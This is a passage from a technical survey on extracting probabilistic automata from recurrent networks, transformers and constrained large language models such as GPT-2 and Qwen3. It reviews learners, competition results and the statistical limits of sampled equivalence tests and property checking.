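All four runs ended when the automaton passed a sampled equivalence query. Each query tests strings resampled from the training data, and the sample grows from 74 strings for the first query to about 1,470 for the 102nd. Passing means, with 95% confidence, that the automaton and the network give distributions in different classes after at most 5% of strings drawn this way. However, there are only 5,461 DNA strings of up to six letters, so a computer could list the network's predictions for all of them.

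Results were much worse on the LSTM trained on Hadoop file-system logs, where all seven extractions ran out of time. Every run except the three-bin quantization described earlier had a large error. Comparing the top three symbols gave an error of 0.23, comparing the ranking of the top three gave 0.39, and comparing the top six gave 0.66. Comparing the ranking of the top six produced an automaton that was wrong on every test log.

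Mayr and colleagues also repeated the three-bin extraction with time limits from two minutes to more than three hours. The number of states rose steadily with the time allowed. The error mostly fell, but it jumped at some of the longer limits.

The last test used two transformers that predicted characters in malicious web requests. Transformers access earlier symbols directly instead of carrying a memory vector from step to step. One had 27,000 parameters and the other 6.5 million, and each predicted the next character correctly more than 97% of the time when given the previous ten. Learning failed for both networks, as even after 12,000 seconds the automata had high error rates and often led to undefined states.

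Mayr and colleagues then used the learner to check whether the two transformers always had the same top character. They gave it a combined target that returns the first transformer's distribution where the two agree and "undefined" where they do not. Within a minute the learner produced an automaton with an undefined state, which proves that the transformers differ. But they already differ on the empty string, so one query to each would have been enough. The disagreement is also weak evidence about normal use, in which both transformers predict from ten characters.

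### The TAYSIR competition

A competition in spring 2023 allowed methods to be compared on the same networks. *TAYSIR Competition* (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes its two tracks, one for networks that accept or reject strings and one for language models. The second track had ten networks, nine recurrent and one transformer. Some of the training data came from SPiCe and the rest from PAutomaC, an earlier contest based on randomly generated finite-state machines. The networks predicted the correct next symbol at only 15% to 45% of positions in their test data.

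Competitors could submit any kind of model. Half of the score depended on error, measured as the mean squared difference between the probabilities that the network and the submitted model assigned to complete strings. The other half depended on memory use and running time.

Mayr and colleagues entered PDFAs learned with QuaNT. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) won with the method in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*. They sorted the probabilities that a network gave to known strings into 10 to 200 equal-sized groups and treated each group as an output symbol. A standard learner for automata with outputs then produced a Moore machine, in which each state has one output. The machine predicts a string's probability by reading the string and returning the average probability of the group at the state it reaches. These machines had 55 to 1,412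 states. They are not PDFAs, since their states have no next-token distributions.

The table gives four of the ten results as Eyraud and colleagues report them. They scaled the errors and used a spectral method as their baseline.

| Task | Source of training data | Network | Moore machine | PDFA (states) | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | random PDFA | recurrent | 0.156 | 0.377 (14) | 0.573 |
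| 3 | random PDFA | recurrent | 0.00004 | 0.0004 (5) | 0.137 |
| 8 | software | recurrent | 0.012 | 0.005 (4) | 0.254 |
| 10 | text | transformer | 0.144 | 0.183 (218) | 0.200 |

The Moore machines had the better overall score on nine tasks and the PDFAs on task 8. On the transformer, the PDFA was only slightly better than the baseline. The PDFA extracted for task 1 did not do especially well either, although a PDFA had generated the training data. So extraction recovered tiny automata exactly in 2019 but did not recover this larger one exactly, at least not in a run of less than six minutes.

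Low errors are hard to interpret here because long strings have very small probabilities. On task 7, which used biological sequences, a five-state PDFA had an error of zero to the precision reported. Its probabilities for the validation strings typically differed from the network's by about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. The network must have given these strings almost no probability, so a model that always output zero would probably have done as well.

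None of the submitted PDFAs had passed its sampled equivalence query. On nine of the ten tasks the learner made only one such query, and Mayr and colleagues report that running the learner for hours gave worse results. Errors on the validation strings predicted the final errors poorly. On task 1 the error rose from 0.0001 in validation to 0.377 in the competition, while on task 2 it fell from about 6,000 to 0.009.

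Extraction was more clearly successful in the track for accept-or-reject networks. On six of its eleven tasks, the leading teams submitted automata with almost no errors, some with as few as two states. But automata with similar error rates can differ greatly in structure. On the sixth task, Muškardin and colleagues extracted an automaton with 18 states that misclassified 2 of 100,000 test strings, while Mayr and colleagues extracted one with 2 states that misclassified 1. When Muškardin and colleagues tested their automaton more aggressively, they found many counterexamples, and the number of states grew substantially. They suspect that the network had learned a regular language but did not follow it on all strings.

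### Recovering next-token probabilities from whole strings

Baumgartner and Verwer also tested the learner from *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries* on the TAYSIR networks. The learner queries only the probabilities of complete strings and uses the strings it has already queried to approximate the infinite sums that define prefix probabilities.

The learner works forward from the start of the string. The probability of stopping immediately is the probability of the empty string, which the learner has exactly. It divides the remaining probability among the symbols in proportion to the total probability of the queried strings that begin with each. After the symbol a, the probability of stopping is the probability of the string "a" divided by the estimated probability of starting with a. The learner divides the rest in the same way and continues down the tree of queried strings.

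For the parity automaton, the true probabilities at the start are 0.5 for a and 0.4 for b. The estimates approach them slowly:

| Longest string queried | Queries | Estimate for a | Estimate for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.346 | 0.554 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.451 | 0.449 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.465 | 0.435 |
| 6 | 127 | 0.485 | 0.415 |

A single next-token query would have returned both numbers exactly. Baumgartner and Verwer prove that the estimates converge to the true values as the tree grows.

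Before that, the errors cancel out along each path. If the estimated probability of reaching a prefix is too low, the estimated probability of stopping there is too high by the same factor, so their product still equals the string's true probability. But this correction can push a stopping probability above 1. The learner can then either query more strings until the probability is no longer above 1, or cap it just below 1 and lose the exact match.

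On the ten TAYSIR language models, this learner produced automata with only 10 to 91 states, usually within half an hour on a laptop. Its error was larger than the winners' on every task. On task 4, for example, its automaton had 10 states and a mean squared error of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, while the winners' machine had 105 states and an error of about 6 × 10⁻¹².

The learner accepted a hypothesis when none of 10,000 random strings showed an error above 0.0001. An automaton that met this limit on every string would have a mean squared error of at most 10⁻⁸, but eight of the ten automata exceeded that. Random strings are a weak test here because most are so improbable that any two models agree on them to within 0.0001. The competition's test strings revealed errors that the random strings had missed, except perhaps on the transformer, where the search had also reached its depth limit.

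### Work since 2023

Carrasco and colleagues have since applied the class-based method to GPT-2, but nobody appears to have published a replication of the 2019 or 2023 tests in 2025 or 2026. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) reviews the wider work on extracting automata from networks. It reports that accurate automata are far harder to extract from LSTMs and similar networks than from the simpler recurrent networks of early studies, and that attempts on transformers have had mixed success.

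The closest new work on transformers is theoretical. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) rewrite a one-layer transformer as a recurrent network, then use spectral learning to approximate that network with a weighted automaton, not a PDFA. The method needs a matrix with a row and a column for every string up to a chosen length. With 33 symbols and a maximum length of three, the matrix has about 1.4 billion entries. Agarwal and colleagues say its size has kept them from testing the method on real transformers.

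The existing tests also don't compare the two main approaches, WL* and the class-based learners, on the same trained networks. The two were tested on different networks with different scores, and the one direct comparison used random automata and a modified version of WL*. The TAYSIR competition's networks and datasets, which can be downloaded from its *Transformers+RNN* page, would allow a fairer comparison.

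## How is the method applied to large language models?

These learners cannot capture all of a large language model's behaviour, because the model has too many tokens and its predictions depend on too much of the preceding text. Researchers instead learn an automaton for one narrow task, such as writing a number, in which only a few symbols can come next at each step. Carrasco and colleagues introduced this approach in *Analyzing Constrained LLM Through PDFA-Learning* and tried it on GPT-2.

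### Tokens, context and access

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and Qwen3 models have about 150,000. A PDFA needs a successor for every pair of state and token, so a 100-state automaton for GPT-2 would have about five million transitions. The learner needs at least one query to determine each transition. GPT-2 has about 2.5 billion possible two-token prefixes.

These models take account of the whole text before the next token. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that transformers of GPT-2's general kind almost surely reach a different internal state after every different text. "Almost surely" means that the random parameter values from which training starts have zero probability of giving two texts the same state, and training by gradient descent does not lead to values that do. They also ran billions of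 comparisons on six models and found no two texts with the same state.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof from internal states to next-token distributions. Exact L* would therefore never merge two prefixes, and its automaton would need a state for every text that fits in the model's context window. However, the proof treats probabilities as real numbers, and computer rounding could make some of them equal. It also sets no minimum size for the differences between distributions, so a coarser comparison can still merge prefixes.

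Companies that serve models over the internet often withhold the next-token distributions that the learner needs. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) requested log-probabilities from 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, for *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Only 164, or 23%, returned any, and these covered the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. The learner in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* needs logits for the whole vocabulary.

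The returned values also varied between identical requests, partly because servers process several users' requests together. A probability near the edge of a bin can therefore change class when the same prefix is queried again.

Providers sometimes change a model without notice. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints and detected 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a change would interrupt only about one in 400 day-long extractions, but anyone repeating the work a year later would more likely than not be querying a different model. Researchers who run a downloadable model themselves can see the full next-token distributions and keep the model fixed.

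### A small automaton as a guide

Carrasco and colleagues reduce the problem by running the language model alongside a small accept-or-reject automaton, the guide, which determines the permitted symbols at each step. Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco (2026), in *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models*, use a simple example, a format for numbers from 0 up to 1:

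| String so far | What the guide permits next |
|---|---|
| empty | 0 |
| 0 | the decimal point |
| 0. | any digit |
| 0. and at least one digit | any digit, or stopping |

The user can add a prompt, a fixed text that precedes every query, and a top-r rule, which keeps only the r most likely symbols. The combination gives every excluded symbol probability zero and rescales the rest. If A(u) is the set of symbols that survive after the prefix u, and T is the original model, the restricted model gives each σ in A(u) the probability

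T′(σ | u) = T(σ | u) / Σ T(ρ | u),

where the sum runs over all ρ in A(u), which can include the end symbol.

For example, suppose the model gives a, b, c and stopping the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the guide forbids stopping and r = 2, only a and b remain, with their probabilities rescaled to 4/7 and 3/7. The learner's target is the model combined with the guide, prompt and top-r rule, so the result may not hold if any of these change.

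The order of the two restrictions can matter. If the guide forbids a instead, applying it first leaves b and c as the top two. Applying the top-2 rule first leaves a and b, and the guide then removes a, so only b remains. A stricter guide might remove both, leaving no symbols.

Iturbide and colleagues found such dead ends in GPT-2. They prompted it for a number from 0 up to 1, kept the 200 most likely tokens at each step, and then applied the number format. All ten digits were possible after "0.". After a digit from 1 to 5, the model could only stop. After any other digit, neither stopping nor another digit was among the top 200 tokens, so generation could not continue. The restricted model produced one of the numbers 0.1 to 0.5 with probability 0.566 and reached a dead end with probability 0.434.

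A generation procedure can also recover from dead ends by going back one symbol, permanently barring the symbol that led to the dead end, and trying again. This never adds a string that the model could not already generate, but it does change the probabilities.

### Ignoring what cannot happen

Under a restriction, there are strings that the combined model can never generate, such as "07" in the number format. The guide has no transition for the 7, so the combination has no meaningful next-token distribution after it, although GPT-2 on its own would still return one. A learner that used GPT-2's distributions for such strings would build states for impossible strings, and might separate two useful states only because of what follows an impossible symbol.

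Carrasco and colleagues therefore change the congruence. Call a prefix possible if the restricted model generates it with positive probability. Two prefixes u and v are now equivalent in either of two cases:

- Both are impossible.
- Both are possible, and for every continuation w that is possible after both, the distributions after uw and vw are in the same class.

Ignoring undefined continuations could make the relation non-transitive, as happens with switching circuits whose outputs are partly unspecified. Suppose the symbol a has probability 0.05 after u and after x but is impossible after v. With ten bins, 0 and 0.05 share a bin, and continuations of va are ignored, so v could match both u and x. But u and x would not match each other if the distributions after ua and xa were completely different.

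Requiring equal support as well fixes this. As Carrasco and colleagues explain in their later paper on congruences, the GPT-2 work combined this condition with quantization and top-r equivalence. If u and v are equivalent, the same symbols are possible after both. Appending one of these symbols to both gives two prefixes that are again equivalent, and the same holds for longer continuations. Equivalent prefixes therefore have the same possible continuations, and the relation is transitive.

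It is easy to check whether two distributions have equal support when the guide creates the zeros, because those zeros are exact. Under a top-r rule, the check is more sensitive to small differences in probability, because two almost identical distributions can have different supports when tokens nearly tie for r-th place.

### Omit-Zero

The learner can save many queries by never examining impossible strings. The tree-based learner QNT extends each state by every symbol in the alphabet. Its variant Omit-Zero extends a state only by symbols with positive probability there and leaves the other transitions undefined. The number format above has 11 symbols and four guide states, or 44 state-symbol pairs. The guide permits only 22 of them, and a top-r rule can remove more.

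Carrasco and colleagues compared Omit-Zero, which does not query impossible strings, with two versions of QNT that do. The standard version handles these queries like any others, while the filtered version detects the zero probability and returns "undefined". On targets with 1,000 states, Omit-Zero was about 24 times as fast as the standard version and about 3 times as fast as the filtered one, so the filter alone made learning about eight times faster. These gains depend on the number of zeros. If an unrestricted model gives every token a positive probability, Omit-Zero has no queries to skip.

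### Symbols made of several tokens

The guide's symbols need not be tokens. A user studying a model's choice of words would rather treat "medicine" as one symbol, even if the tokenizer, the program that converts text into tokens, splits it into several. Carrasco and colleagues give such a symbol the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the tokenizer turns σ into the tokens o₁, …, oₖ, then

T(σ | u) = T(o₁ | u) · T(o₂ | u o₁) · … · T(oₖ | u o₁ … oₖ₋₁).

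A symbol of three tokens with probabilities 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8 gets their product, 0.004. Computing this takes three next-token distributions instead of one. The formula also requires care when one symbol's tokens begin another's, because the two symbols overlap. For example, the product for "science" includes the cases in which the model writes "science fiction".

The result depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. GPT-2's tokenizer treats a space as part of the word that follows, so "medicine" becomes a different token sequence when a space precedes it. An optional setting adds a space to the start of a text. If the user converts each symbol separately and leaves this setting off, the model evaluates run-together text such as "The womanmedicine".

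Carrasco and colleagues learned automata for the professions that GPT-2 associates with "The man" and "The woman", and found that the tokenizer setting changed the results. The effect can differ between words, because the tokenizer may split one word into three pieces and leave another whole. Suppose two professions have products of 0.004 and 0.001 without the space, and 0.03 and 0.06 with it. After rescaling, the first profession's share falls from 80% to 33%, although the model has not changed. A difference between "The man" and "The woman" is therefore weak evidence of bias in GPT-2 unless it appears with the space included, as in ordinary text.

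Even with the right spaces, the product of token probabilities covers only one way of dividing the text into tokens. A model could also produce the same word from smaller pieces. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) points out that a string's true probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its tokenizations, though the standard one usually accounts for most of it.

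Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, estimated that ignoring the other tokenizations changes the log-likelihood by at most 0.5% in most cases, and by more for text with long, complex words. For a word of probability 0.01, a 0.5% change in the logarithm is a change of about 2% in the probability. An error of that size would seldom matter with ten bins but could matter with a thousand.

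*Transducing Language Models* (2026) offers a more systematic way to convert a model over tokens into a model over bytes or words. It uses finite-state transducers, which are automata that translate one string into another. The method leaves out unlikely token sequences to save time, and lowering the cut-off makes the result more accurate but slower to compute. A learner could query the converted model instead of multiplying the probabilities of one fixed tokenization.

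### Ten thousand numbers from GPT-2

Carrasco and colleagues also tested whether an extracted automaton generates the same numbers as the restricted GPT-2. They compared samples of 10,000 numbers from the automaton with numbers generated by Outlines, a program that makes a language model follow a given format.

In the first version of the experiment, the symbols were single digits. Three statistical tests found no difference between the distributions, with p-values of 0.64, 0.49 and 0.86. In the second version, the symbols were GPT-2's own numerical tokens, which can contain several digits. A test that sorted the numbers into 10 bins again found no difference (p = 0.76), but finer tests found clear differences.

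A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same distribution. A high p-value means the test did not detect a difference, but the distributions may still differ. If each sample contains 10,000 numbers and a bin holds a tenth of them, chance alone typically makes the two proportions differ by about 0.4 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a real difference of half a point in one bin.

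A coarse test can also miss large differences within its bins. If the ten bins are equally wide, the test compares only the first digit after the decimal point, so it would find no difference between GPT-2 and an automaton that wrote 0.21 whenever GPT-2 would write 0.29. This may be why the token-level automaton passed the coarse test and failed the finer ones, since quantization can merge prefixes that favour different tokens when the vocabulary is large.

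### Newer models

The same group has since applied guided learning to newer models. Iturbide and colleagues tested whether restricted versions of four Qwen3 models could generate a given string, but did not use the string's probability. The learner therefore returns an ordinary automaton instead of a PDFA. No one appears to have published a PDFA learned from a large model newer than GPT-2.

The model was prompted for a real number between 0 and 1 in scientific notation. The guide allowed any number in decimal or scientific notation, using the ten digits, a minus sign, a decimal point and the letter e. The smallest automaton for this format has nine states.

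In the first runs, the models used their full vocabularies with no cut-off. Every number then has positive probability, so the correct answer is the guide itself, which the learner did not quite find. The table gives these results and the strings that each model generated most often under its recommended settings.

| Model | States learned | Seconds | Most common strings under recommended settings |
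|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8 | 42.7 | 1.234… and 0.345… |
| Qwen3-4B-2507 | 8 | 39.5 | 1.23e-1 only |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7 | 301.3 | 6.23…, 6.28… and 6.32… |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 | 8 | 243.6 | 6.28e-1 only |

All four automata passed their sampled equivalence queries but still accepted strings that are not numbers. Iturbide and colleagues then made the query's error limits ten times stricter for Qwen3-4B-2507. The learner found the correct nine states, but took 419 seconds instead of 40. The researchers expected a similar slowdown for the other models, which would mean close to an hour for the larger ones.

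Restricting each step to the 20 most likely tokens made learning harder. The learner stopped at more than nine states for all four models, because whether a digit is among the top 20 depends on the earlier text. Keeping only the r most likely tokens therefore reduces the number of symbols at each step but can increase the number of states.

The recommended settings, which also remove less likely tokens by their cumulative probability, led to a different failure. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, the learner's result, reached within two minutes, was that the model could generate no numbers. This was wrong, because the model could generate some strings, though fewer than 100. The equivalence query missed them because none were among its test strings, half of which were random sequences of symbols and half of which came from the number format.

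Iturbide and colleagues then asked about prefixes, which made positive answers easier to find. Learning ended with four-state automata for three of the models and usually with seven states for Qwen3-4B. But these automata can be too simple. If 1.23e-1 is the only string a model can generate, an automaton for its prefixes needs nine states, one for each of the eight prefixes and one for everything else. The learner accepted an automaton with four states because random test strings rarely begin with 1.2.

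### Searching and recording without merging

For questions about short outputs, a researcher can explore the tree of possible strings without learning an automaton. Iturbide and colleagues did this for Qwen3-4B with strings of up to four symbols. When prompted for a number between −1 and 1, the model gave a valid answer with probability about 0.5 and never generated a negative number. When prompted for a positive integer, it gave a valid answer with probability about 0.78.

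*BEAVER* (2025) uses a similar tree to bound the probability that a model's output meets a requirement. The total probability of the complete strings that satisfy the requirement is a lower bound. Adding the probability of all unfinished strings gives an upper bound, and the gap narrows as the search continues. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) keeps only the most likely tokens at each step and then checks probabilistic properties of the resulting text. These searches cannot create errors by merging different prefixes. However, the tree can grow exponentially with output length, whereas an automaton can reuse its states for strings of any length.

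Another option is to use symbols larger than tokens. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds finite-state machines from records of AI agents at work, connecting each step to those that directly followed it. The method needs no queries and takes milliseconds, and the machines can help predict an agent's next step or an impending failure. Because the method learns only from these records, it cannot check what would follow a sequence missing from them.

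### Nested brackets

A guide does not help if recognizing the permitted strings requires unlimited memory. For example, checking that brackets are balanced requires counting, as does checking for equal numbers of a's and b's. In *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) instead represent strings as trees. Each opening bracket has two branches, one for what it encloses and one that starts with its matching closing bracket and continues with the rest of the string.

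A tree automaton assigns a state to every subtree, working from the leaves to the root. For balanced brackets, two states are enough, one for "a balanced string" and one for "a closing bracket followed by a balanced string". Deeper nesting makes the tree larger but doesn't require more states.

Da Silva and Yovine used this method on a transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets. The network is a classifier that reads the whole string and answers yes or no, so the learner again received no next-token distributions. An earlier method assumes that a network rejects unbalanced strings, and the network's answers on those strings never affect the automaton. Under this assumption, the learner needed only 136 queries and found two states, which gave exactly the grammar of balanced brackets.

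When the learner also used the network's outputs on unbalanced strings, the automaton grew to 53 states and learning took 13,594 queries. The network accepted 9,535 of the 12,001 unbalanced strings that the learner tried. About half had too many opening brackets and half too many closing ones. This shows that the two-state grammar described the training task much better than it described the network. The acceptance rate doesn't estimate the network's usual error rate, because the learner chose the strings as it went.

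Tree automata require the user to say in advance which symbols open and close a nested part, and the learner is guaranteed to stop only if some tree automaton matches the network. They are also not always smaller than ordinary automata. An ordinary automaton can represent an artificial target that accepts every string with one state, but the new learner needed 21. Because queries to a transformer were slow, da Silva and Yovine used looser error limits for it than for their artificial targets, 0.05 instead of 0.005.

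## What does agreement on next tokens guarantee?

An extracted automaton can agree with its target on the prefixes in the learner's table, on the strings drawn for a test, or on every string. WL* guarantees agreement within the tolerance on the table's prefixes, but a few thousand rows cover little of what a network can generate. A perfect equivalence query would establish agreement on every string. QuaNT could make such queries because its targets were PDFAs, but no practical method exists for a large trained network. For such a network, the learner relies on testing a sample of strings, which supports only a claim about most strings of the kind sampled.

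### What a passed test shows

A sampled test draws strings from some distribution and checks whether the two models disagree on any of them. If the models disagree on a randomly drawn string with probability ε, they agree on all m independently drawn strings with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). With m = (1/ε) ln(1/δ) strings, an automaton with this error rate passes the test with probability at most δ.

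A learner may test many hypotheses, and each test is another chance for a bad one to pass. Angluin's solution, which Mayr and colleagues adopt for PDFAs, is to let the i-th test pass a bad hypothesis with probability at most δ/2ⁱ. These probabilities add up to less than δ however many tests the learner runs. The i-th test then needs

mᵢ = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

strings. For ε = δ = 0.01, that is 530 strings for the first test and 1,154 for the tenth. Confidence is cheap and accuracy is expensive. Dividing δ by ten adds 230 strings to each test, while dividing ε by ten makes each test ten times as large.

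Weiss and colleagues instead limit every test to 500 samples. If 500 strings sampled from the target show no disagreement, the disagreement rate is at most ln(20)/500, or about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. An automaton with a higher rate would fail the test at least 95% of the time. This bound is for a single test, and correcting for repeated tests raises it to 1.3% for the fifth hypothesis.

WL* checks every prefix of each sampled string, so the 0.6% limit applies to strings with a disagreement at one or more prefixes. Five hundred strings of ten symbols each give 5,500 comparisons, but comparisons along one string are not independent, so the limit does not become eleven times stricter.

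The limit holds only for strings from the test's distribution. For example, the 21-state automaton that counts up to ten is wrong on one in 1,024 strings from the earlier model, which generates some a's followed by equally many b's. The automaton therefore passes a test on 500 strings from that model 61% of the time.

A poor choice of distribution can let a much worse automaton pass. Suppose the test uses random strings of 20 a's and b's and compares the models only at the end of each string. The target can generate very few of these strings, and it always stops after a prefix it can't generate. An automaton that always stops immediately therefore disagrees with the target on only ten of roughly a million test strings. It will almost certainly pass, even though it generates only the empty string and the target always begins with an a.

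Learners that run out of time or space often stop after failing a test. Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, derive a weaker limit for this case. If k of the m test strings show a disagreement, the limit rises from ε to

(mε + ln C(m, k)) / (m − k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k strings out of m. With ε = δ = 0.01 and five disagreements among 530 strings, the limit is 6.1%. They prove this for accept-or-reject automata, but the argument only counts disagreements, so it also works for PDFAs.

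### How errors add up over a string

At t = 0.1, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 count as equal. If the automaton gives each symbol of a 20-symbol string probability 0.5 and the target gives each 0.6, the target's probability for the whole string is 1.2²⁰, or about 38, times the automaton's. The ratio can grow faster when probabilities are small. Probabilities of 0.001 and 0.1 are also within tolerance, and one such symbol changes the string's probability by a factor of 100.

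The absolute difference is tiny, however, because the two probabilities in the 20-symbol example are about 0.000001 and 0.000037. Baumgartner and Verwer limit this absolute difference, but their experiments show that an automaton can meet such a limit and still detect anomalies poorly. They trained a recurrent network on normal Hadoop file-system logs and used it to detect abnormal ones, scoring each log by its least likely entry. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random abnormal log scores as more suspicious than a random normal one. The network's AUC was 0.99. A one-state automaton met an error limit of 0.00001 on whole strings, but its AUC was 0.4, which is worse than guessing. With a limit of 0.0000001, the automaton had 14 states and an AUC of 0.92.

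A single wrong merge can also remain hidden until late in a string. On logs from a supercomputer, one of their automata closely matched the network for the first seven repetitions of a log entry, then underestimated the probability by several orders of magnitude.

For many purposes, the probability of one particular string matters less than the probability of a set of strings, such as all those that contain a forbidden symbol. The total variation distance between the two distributions over whole strings is the largest error that the automaton can make for any set. Next-token errors limit this distance. Write d(u) for the total variation distance between the two next-token distributions after the prefix u, and w(u) for the target's probability of generating a string that begins with u. Then

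distance over whole strings ≤ Σ w(u) · d(u),

where the sum runs over all prefixes u.

To see why, suppose the two models generate strings side by side and, while they share a prefix u, draw their next tokens jointly so that the tokens match as often as possible. The two next-token distributions share 1 − d(u) of their probability, so the tokens differ with probability d(u). Both models reach u together with probability at most w(u), so the strings first differ right after u with probability at most w(u)d(u). Summing this over all prefixes bounds the probability that the finished strings differ. The same bound applies to the difference between the probabilities the two models give any set of strings, because that difference is at most the probability that exactly one of the finished strings is in the set.

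The sum is the expected total of the next-token distances along a string drawn from the target, including the step where the string ends. The same argument works with prefix probabilities from the automaton, which are easier to compute. The parity automaton generates 11.5 symbols per string on average, so it makes 12.5 choices, including the choice to stop. If a network's next-token distribution is within 0.001 of the automaton's after every prefix, the distance between their distributions over whole strings is at most 0.0125. With a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is 1.25, which is uninformative because the distance never exceeds 1.

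The limit can be much larger than the true distance. Suppose one model generates 20 symbols, each a with probability 0.5 and otherwise b, and the other does the same with probability 0.6. The limit is 20 × 0.1 = 2, but the true distance is 0.34. The limit is nearly exact when each error is easy to see in the output. If the target always emits 20 a's and the automaton emits b instead of a with probability 0.01 at each step, the limit is 0.2 and the true distance is 0.18.

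Kullback–Leibler divergence has no such slack, because the divergence over whole strings is exactly the sum of the expected next-token divergences, as Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*. In the example with 0.5 and 0.6, each step contributes about 0.029 bits, for a total of 0.59 bits. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is then at most 0.45, a bound much closer to the true 0.34.

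Clark and Thollard's learning guarantee depends on the expected string length because divergence accumulates with length. *PAC-Learnability of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite State Automata in Terms of Variation Distance* bounds the number of samples without using the expected length.

A user can also estimate the distance over whole strings directly. Price and colleagues observe that next-token queries along a string x give its exact probability under each model, and so the ratio between the two. With T(x) for the target's probability and A(x) for the automaton's, the distance is the average of

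max(0, 1 − A(x)/T(x))

over strings drawn from the target. Every value lies between 0 and 1, so 738 strings are enough to estimate the average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. For strings of 20 tokens, this takes about 15,000 queries to the network. If a server returns slightly different probabilities each time, the user has to average repeated queries, or the noise will look like a real distance.

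Logarithmic errors can grow faster than the length of the string when a model continues its own text, because an early mistake can lead to prefixes that the target rarely produces. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) measures this effect in neural text generators by comparing the error accumulated over the model's own text with the average error per step on reference text, multiplied by the number of steps. The two are equal if errors merely add up. In those experiments, the error began to amplify at a length of 15 tokens. Automata with guessed transitions could have the same problem.

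### Which properties carry over?

If the automaton's next-token distribution is within t of the target's after every string, some properties of the automaton also hold for the target, but others may not.

The automaton's most likely next token is certain to be the target's too only where its probability exceeds every other token's by more than 2t, which the user can check by reading the automaton. In the parity automaton, a leads b by 0.45 in the "odd" state but by only 0.1 in "even". At t = 0.1, b could therefore be more likely than a in the target after a prefix that reaches "even". With a tolerance below 0.05, a is certain to be the target's most likely next token in both states.

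It is harder to tell whether the target can generate a forbidden string, because a symbol with probability 0 in the automaton can have probability up to t in the target. With t = 0.1 and 20 steps, a symbol that never appears in the automaton's strings could appear in 88% of the target's. A string that is impossible in the automaton is guaranteed to be impossible in the target only if the two models also have the same support after every string, as they do when a guide enforces the zeros. A string that the automaton can generate is also possible in the target if the automaton gives every symbol in it, and the stop at its end, a probability above t. In practice, it is easier to query the network at each step of the string.

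The average length depends on the stopping probability, which is often small compared with the tolerance. The table gives the average length for a model that stops with the same probability at every step.

| Stopping probability | Average number of symbols |
|---|---|
| 0.06 | 15.7 |
| 0.05 | 19 |
| 0.04 | 24 |
| 0.01 | 99 |
| 0 | the model never stops |

If the automaton's stopping probability is 0.05, a tolerance of 0.01 puts the target's average string length between 15.7 and 24. With a tolerance of 0.05, the target might never stop. So the tolerance has to be well below the smallest stopping probability.

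A small distance over whole strings also allows a large error in the average length. A distance of 0.001 allows one string in a thousand to have a million symbols, which adds 1,000 to the average. If the user cuts all strings off at length N, the error in the average is at most N times the distance.

When two prompts are compared, each probability can be off by up to t, so their difference can be off by up to 2t. Suppose automata for two prompts, such as "The man" and "The woman" in the GPT-2 experiment by Carrasco and colleagues, give a profession probabilities of 0.30 and 0.22. At t = 0.05, the target's difference could be anything from −0.02 to 0.18, so even its direction is uncertain. The sign is certain only if the difference between the automata exceeds 2t. For a longer output, the distance over whole strings replaces t for each prompt. The error can also hide a bias. If a learner learns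 one automaton for both prompts and merges the prefixes that end in them, the automaton shows no difference, even though the target's probabilities can differ by as much as 2t.

### Checking a property with a limit on the error

One way to check whether a network meets a requirement is to learn an automaton from it and check the automaton. Mayr, Yovine and Visca show what this proves for networks that accept or reject strings. If the automaton passed its sampled test and never violates the requirement, then with confidence 1 − δ, strings that the network accepts in violation of the requirement make up at most a share ε of the test distribution. If the automaton does violate the requirement, the violations may be errors in the automaton rather than violations by the network. The limit on the error does little to rule this out, because violations are usually rare and may all fall within the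 share ε on which the automaton and the network disagree.

The researchers encountered this problem with a recurrent network trained on sequences of actions from a car's cruise controller. The requirement was that the driver must accelerate between one braking and the next. The network was 99.91% accurate on test sequences. Five of the automata extracted from it violated the requirement, but the network rejected every violating sequence that the checker produced. They then drew two million more sequences for each of these automata and again found no violating sequence that both the automaton and the network accepted.

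Mayr, Yovine and Visca therefore prefer to learn the set of violations directly, meaning the strings that the network accepts and the requirement forbids. Each membership query checks a string against both the network and the requirement. If the learned automaton accepts no strings, then with confidence 1 − δ, a string drawn from the test distribution is a violation with probability at most ε. If the automaton accepts any string, the network certainly violates the requirement, because the learner creates an accepting state only after a query has found a real violation.

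On the cruise controller, this method found no violations. It took about half a second with an error limit of one string in 10,000, whereas extraction at that accuracy did not finish in 200 seconds. The researchers also trained a network on sequences from a shopping site, and planted some in which a customer checked out with an empty cart. The network was 100% accurate on its test data. The method found the violations and returned an automaton showing that they occurred whenever a logged-in customer viewed the product list.

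An empty result remains a statistical claim, and it can be wrong, as it was for Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507.

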